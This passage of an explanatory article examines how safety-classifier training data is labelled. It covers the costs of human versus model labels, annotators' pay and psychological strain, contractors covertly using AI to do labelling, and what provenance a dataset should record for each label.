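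Newer methods also choose where to use human labels. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide one budget between cheap models, expensive models and people, and send people more of the items whose labels the models leave most uncertain. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method for collecting labels from more people in the demographic groups whose judgements a model predicts worst. For a dataset like DICES, that would mean spending more on the groups of raters a model is least able to replace.

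### What a label costs

In Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, crowdworkers' labels cost about 8.3 cents each and GPT-5.2's cost about 0.11 cents each on the same task, a ratio of 77 to 1. The comments were short, and a model that rereads a 300-line rule document with every conversation will cost more, but its cost would have to rise 77-fold to reach the human price.

The price of a human label varies far more because annotators' pay does. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. Experts are paid more. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed platforms advertising between $24 and $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. At half a minute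 per conversation, roughly the pace of the reviewers in the GitHub study, a label costs 12.5 cents at $15 an hour and $2.50 at $300 an hour.

For the hypothetical 10,000 conversations, with three people per item at $15 an hour and the model at the TikTok price, the bill would be:

| Work | Labels | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model labels everything | 10,000 | $11 |
| People audit 500 conversations | 1,500 | $188 |
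| People read everything the model flagged | 3,285 | $411 |
| People read everything | 30,000 | $3,750 |

These figures leave out management, training and the contractor's fee, but an audit is still cheap. Labelling all 1.19 million items in Qwen3Guard's training set this way would cost about $446,000 in wages. A large AI company could afford that, and the time needed is probably a bigger obstacle. The labelling would take nearly 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work for one person, and the developer would have to start again after a major change of policy.

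Human labels cost more than model labels even when pay is very low. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan data labellers who often earn a few dollars a day. If they earn $4 for eight hours, a label that takes half a minute costs 0.4 cents, about four times as much as one from GPT-5.2. A worker in Colombia quoted in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) earned between 5 and 25 cents per task.

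Poor conditions can also make the labels worse. In the American survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Of those who worked to a time estimate, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union helped run the survey, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, a developer who treats such labels as the correct answers should at least find out whether the annotators had enough time.

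### What the work does to people

The best measurements of distress in this kind of work come from content moderators, who review posts, images and videos for online platforms. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

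A single survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, and it misses anyone who had already quit. But its high response rate makes it more convincing than earlier anonymous surveys, which may have attracted the people who were suffering most. However, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

Labelling chatbot data mostly means reading text, which may be easier to bear than watching video, but some workers have to produce the harmful material themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers, who attack chatbots to expose their weaknesses, must repeatedly draw out disturbing content and document it. In lawsuits against the labelling company Scale AI, workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as how to poison a person. Scale told AFP that it warns workers beforehand, lets them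 stop at any time and offers mental-health support.

Other accounts are worse. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now an officer of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he annotated pornography for eight hours a day and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. In a report by the labour rights group Equidem, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, data workers describe days of up to 20 hours and severe psychological harm, including suicidal thoughts. These accounts show that the work can cause serious harm, but not how often it does. Anthropic's red-team reviewers, who were well supported, reported little distress by contrast.

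Routing only flagged conversations to people mostly spares them harmless ones. In the hypothetical collection, 700 of the 10,000 conversations are toxic. The model flags 1,095, of which 630 are toxic, so people read 89% fewer conversations but see only 10% fewer toxic ones. At 120 conversations an hour, a reader sees about 69 toxic ones an hour instead of 8.

Whether this harms workers depends on how their employer uses the saved time. The same people would be slightly better off if they read for a tenth as long, but their exposure would rise about eightfold if they worked full days on flagged material from a larger collection. None of these studies compares workers before and after routing, but the link between daily exposure and distress is a reason to worry about full days of flagged material.

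Routing by uncertainty instead gives people more ambiguous items and fewer blatant ones, which a model can usually label with confidence. This work is probably less distressing to read, but each decision is harder. Spence and DeMarco note that moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds per item. An employer who bases the time allowance on the average item before routing will give people too little time once the easy items are gone. Mixing in random items for the audit would reduce the share of toxic and difficult texts people see, and would also measure the model's errors.

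### Are the "human" labels human?

An audit assumes that a person made the judgement. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people in a group of thousands were "let go for it all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors interviewed, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

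Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The report relies on a few anonymous workers and internal documents, so it can't establish how common any of this is. It also covers work to improve chatbots in general, not toxicity labeling. But detection is clearly difficult. Under the instructions in one internal document, reviewers were not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and were to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead.

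If annotators copy labels from the model under audit, the audit overstates how often the model agrees with people. Suppose the true agreement is 82%, and a fifth of the "human" labels are copied from the model. Measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 100%, or 85.6%. That 3.6-point error is larger than the 3.4-point margin of a 500-item audit. Prediction-powered inference also becomes less accurate, because the copied labels hide a fifth of the model's bias. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would narrow the margin but leave the error in place. A developer can guard against copying by including items that have known correct labels and that the model is known to get wrong.

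Papers can also wrongly describe model-generated labels as human. The GLiGuard paper of May 2026 calls WildGuard's training labels human-annotated, although many came from GPT-4 and Rao and colleagues describe only the test set that way. The error didn't change how GLiGuard was trained, but someone who relied on the description might use the labels to measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people, and find misleadingly high agreement because many of the labels are GPT-4's own.

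### What a dataset should record

A note in the documentation such as "labelled by humans and GPT-4" is too coarse to prevent this, because later users split datasets and mix them with others. The dataset must record the source of each label individually.

| What to record | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what chose the label | Annotator 17, or the exact model version | Testing a model only on labels it didn't supply |
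| Version of the policy and prompt | Harassment policy, version 3 | Finding labels that predate a change of rules |
| What the annotator saw | The response without the question, with no model suggestion | Explaining labels that look wrong |
| Every label before merging | Toxic, toxic, safe, and a model probability of 0.62 | Merging them again by a better method |
| Chance of human review | 1 in 20 | Design-based supervised learning |
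| Later changes | Changed to safe by a reviewer in March | Separating corrections from first judgements |

The GLiGuard paper gives an example of why the third row matters. Zaratiana and colleagues looked at prompts their guard had supposedly misjudged and found "Yes, that is the one" labelled unsafe in the Aegis 2.0 data. Annotators had judged the whole dialogue, but the benchmark kept only a fragment of it, and no human or model annotator could get the label right from that fragment alone.

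A developer can keep the model's probabilities at almost no cost by storing them when the model labels each item. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that combining these probabilities with human labels can make later estimates more precise than using the model's verdicts alone with the human labels. For human labels, the record should also include how long the annotator took and whether AI assistance was allowed. Neither detail proves that a person did the work, but if an annotator labelled a run of long conversations in two seconds each, those labels are worth checking.
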